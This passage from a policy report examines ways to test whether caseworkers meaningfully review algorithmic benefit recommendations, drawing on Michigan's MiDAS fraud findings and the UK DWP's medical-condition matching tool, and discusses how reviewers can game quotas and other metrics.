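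The calculation also assumes that the seeded errors resemble real ones. If all 60 involve extra paydays, the office does not learn how its reviewers handle disability claims.

### Deciding again without the score

An agency can look for errors it hasn't anticipated by taking a random sample of finished cases, hiding the score and the first decision, and having a different worker decide each case from the primary evidence. If the two decisions differ, a third person works out which was right. The agency can then estimate the correction rate and the false override rate on real files.

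This takes much more time than seeding errors. If 10 percent of the recommendations are wrong, the agency has to examine 600 cases to find about 60 wrong recommendations. At 45 minutes each, that takes 450 hours, not counting the third person's time.

The second worker can be wrong too, and some questions have no clear answer. Two careful people may disagree about whether someone's back pain prevents her from working. The agency should therefore have two workers separately decide the same sample of cases without seeing the score. If they disagree with each other in 8 percent of cases, a 10 percent disagreement with the original reviewer is little evidence that the score misled the reviewer.

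A variation of this test can measure how much the score changes people's decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who decided cases without AI with others who decided the same cases after seeing its advice. Suppose 80 percent of caseworkers who don't see a score would approve Joan Pruitt's renewal, but only 30 percent of those who see "income over limit" would. Approval falls by 50 points out of a possible 80, so the score changes the decisions of about 63 percent of the caseworkers who would otherwise have disagreed with it. Researchers can average these figures separately for cases where the advice was right and where it was wrong.

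*Beyond AI advice* counts the effect as zero when people move away from the advice. This is sensible for measuring acceptance, but an agency that copied this method would overlook reviewers who reject a correct flag because they dislike the software.

A blind second decision can't expose a faulty rule if the second worker has to follow the same rule. If the rule wrongly requires averaging wages, for example, she will average them too, and the two decisions will match. Someone also needs to compare the rule with the law.

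### Unflagged cases in the queue

Reviewers who see only flagged cases can't find the mistakes the software missed. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests that reviewers also check randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that they can't just assume everyone they check deserves suspicion.

In the earlier example, an agency has 10,000 SNAP cases, and its software flags 600 and leaves 200 mistakes among the other 9,400. If the agency adds 300 unflagged cases to the review queue, reviewers should find about six mistakes. If they find six, the agency can estimate that the software missed about 190 in total, but because the sample is so small, the real number could be anywhere from about 70 to 400.

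The unflagged cases also show whether reviewers find mistakes that aren't there. If only 2 percent of these cases contain a mistake but a reviewer finds fault with 30 percent, she is probably seeing problems because she expects them. Unflagged cases also provide a baseline for the software. A reported 21 percent of Universal Credit reviews find an error, but if randomly chosen claims contained errors just as often, the software would be selecting claims no better than chance.

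The test works only if reviewers can't tell which cases the software flagged, so the screen must not show the score. The agency would need to hide it in one part of the queue and test how reviewers react to it in another. Each case added for the test also means checking a household that the software did not flag. The agency can limit the burden on these households by using documents it already has and continuing to pay them during the check.

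### Time and evidence logs

Software can record how long a reviewer had a file open, which documents she opened and when she made her decision. Such logs cover every case and cost almost nothing.

Logs are much better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. A reviewer who closed a 20-page file after four seconds did not read it, but a file left open for 20 minutes may not have been read either, because the reviewer may have been away from the desk. A short review can also be adequate, since Joan's pay stubs take only a minute to check properly.

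MiDAS recorded each stage of a fraud case with either an employee's name or the word "batch," which meant the computer had made the change. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a witness for the unemployment agency reviewed Kristen Mendyk's file and said that an examiner had found her guilty of fraud. But the log had "batch" beside the final stages, which took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

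The agency found that Michelle Davison had committed fraud because she hadn't answered a questionnaire, which she said she had never received. The agency's rules required that finding whenever someone failed to respond, so although her log listed employees beside every entry but one, their names are no evidence that anyone considered whether she had lied.

### MiDAS with and without investigators

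MiDAS allows a rare comparison between decisions made by a computer alone and decisions that involved staff. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the review results for 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that claimants had not appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
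|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of some of the computer-only cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) compared it with a reversal rate of about 44 percent for cases with some staff involvement. That comparison makes the difference between the two groups look larger than it turned out to be.

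The table includes only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it leaves out claimants whom investigators cleared after reviewing a flag. Its figures therefore don't establish that investigators removed about half of the errors.

This gap makes it impossible to calculate the correction rate. Suppose the computer referred 1,000 cases to investigators and 850 of the flags were wrong, the same share as in the computer-only group. If the investigators cleared 732 of those 850 people and upheld all 150 correct flags, 118 of the 268 remaining fraud findings, or 44 percent, would be wrong, and the correction rate would be 86 percent. If instead only 440 of the 1,000 flags were wrong and the investigators upheld all 1,000, 44 percent of the findings would still be wrong, but the correction rate would be zero.

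The agency also didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. And a reversal doesn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of these claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The figures also leave out 4,955 cases resolved on appeal, where judges had upheld only 8 percent of the agency's misrepresentation findings, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

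The comparison does show that involving an investigator was far from enough to make the findings reliable, since the agency later withdrew about 9,900 findings that had involved an investigator.

By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. According to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), in 72 percent of those reversals the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15 percent, the agency reached the claimant and got new information. In 5 percent, or about 340 cases, the claimant had not been overpaid, which an investigator could presumably have noticed by checking the amounts.

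Most of these mistakes therefore came from a rule that staff also applied. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that employees used the same "logic trees," or fixed decision rules, as MiDAS. Claimants who answered the questionnaire might fare no better than those who didn't, because certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant indicated that she had made an honest mistake.

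CSG, a consulting company, had also given the agency advice that would have discouraged examiners from disagreeing with the system. It recommended that examiners review the system's proposed decisions but get a manager's approval for any decision that contradicted the system. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination," though that reluctance may have been one of the few things protecting claimants.

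These employees would have scored very well on a test whose answer key was based on the logic trees. The key has to be based on the law and the evidence instead, and preferably written by someone outside the agency. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified. The ban should prevent cases like Mendyk's, but an examiner who applies the same rules by hand could still produce cases like Davison's.

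### The UK tool for matching medical conditions

In February 2025, *Unreliable AI usage by DWP risks vulnerable people*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, summarized a Big Issue report about the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. According to the summary, the department had used an AI tool to determine who was eligible for disability benefits, and staff had to correct 65 percent of cases. If so, they overrode the tool far more often than reviewers do in almost any other system.

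The Department for Work and Pensions' own account, *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, describes a more limited tool. Employment and Support Allowance is a benefit for people whose health or disability limits their work. The tool matches the medical conditions that people type into their online applications to the department's list of recognized conditions. It doesn't decide eligibility. After the software registers a claim, an agent reviews it and decides whether to award the benefit.

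The first version, introduced in 2020, compared spelling rather than meaning. It turned "chronic fatigue" into "chronic renal failure" and matched a partial foot amputation to "partially sighted." It got only 35 percent of conditions right. The 65 percent it got wrong is a share of conditions. A person may list several conditions, so the share of claims that needed a correction could be different.

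The 65 percent figure also appears to come from subtraction. The department reasons that if 35 percent of matches were right, agents had to update the rest by hand. That would be the actual override rate only if agents corrected every wrong match and left every right one alone, and the department doesn't report how often they did either. The figure is therefore best read as the tool's error rate, and it can't be used to calculate how often agents corrected those errors.

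The agents probably did catch many of the mistakes. Anyone who sees "chronic fatigue" beside "chronic renal failure" can tell that something is wrong, and people have little reason to trust a tool that fails two times out of three.

The more difficult test came in 2024, when the department switched to a language model that takes account of meaning. It matched 87 percent of 360 sample conditions correctly, and the department now reports a monthly average of 91.4 percent. At that rate, an agent who accepts every match will get 86 of every 1,000 conditions wrong. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study made less effort when they had better software, and the department's agents could do the same.

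The Department for Work and Pensions acknowledges the risk that human review won't be meaningful. It trains agents not to simply accept the result, and a task on their screen reminds them to check the condition code. These precautions are sensible, but neither measures whether agents catch wrong matches. The department had planned to record live matches for a couple of days and have staff check a sample, but it hasn't done so because operations staff "seem to be content with the current accuracy."

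The agents' contentment is weak evidence, since they would also be content if they had stopped noticing mistakes. The department doesn't explain how it calculates the 91.4 percent. If it counts a match as correct whenever an agent leaves it unchanged, every error an agent misses raises the figure. The department could test whether agents catch errors by adding 60 matches it knows are wrong and counting how many they correct. If each match takes a minute to check, the test would take an hour of agents' time.

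### When a measure becomes a target

Suppose an agency is worried about nominal review, so it orders every reviewer to override at least 10 percent of recommendations. Martin already complies. Ruth does too, until the developers improve the software and only 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. To reach 100 overrides, she now has to reverse at least 80 correct recommendations. If the software instead gets worse and 300 recommendations are wrong, she could meet her quota and still leave 200 people wrongly refused.

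Pressure to keep overrides low causes the opposite problem, as it did among Poland's job center advisers.

The better measures can also fail when used as targets. If the agency rewards only a high correction rate, reviewers can reach it by overriding everything doubtful, so the agency also has to report the false override rate. If it rewards catching seeded errors, reviewers will warn each other about details that reveal the test files, such as an employer name the tester often reuses. A minimum review time encourages reviewers to leave files open while they do something else, and a requirement to open every document encourages them to click through without reading.

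An agency can reduce these incentives by using the results to fix screens, rules and caseloads rather than to appraise individual reviewers. It should also change the seeded errors often and let someone outside the office design them. Comparing the seeded-error results with a blind second review of real cases will reveal some gaming. If reviewers catch 95 percent of seeded errors but only 60 percent of the real errors found by the second review, the seeded errors are too easy or the reviewers have learned to recognize them.
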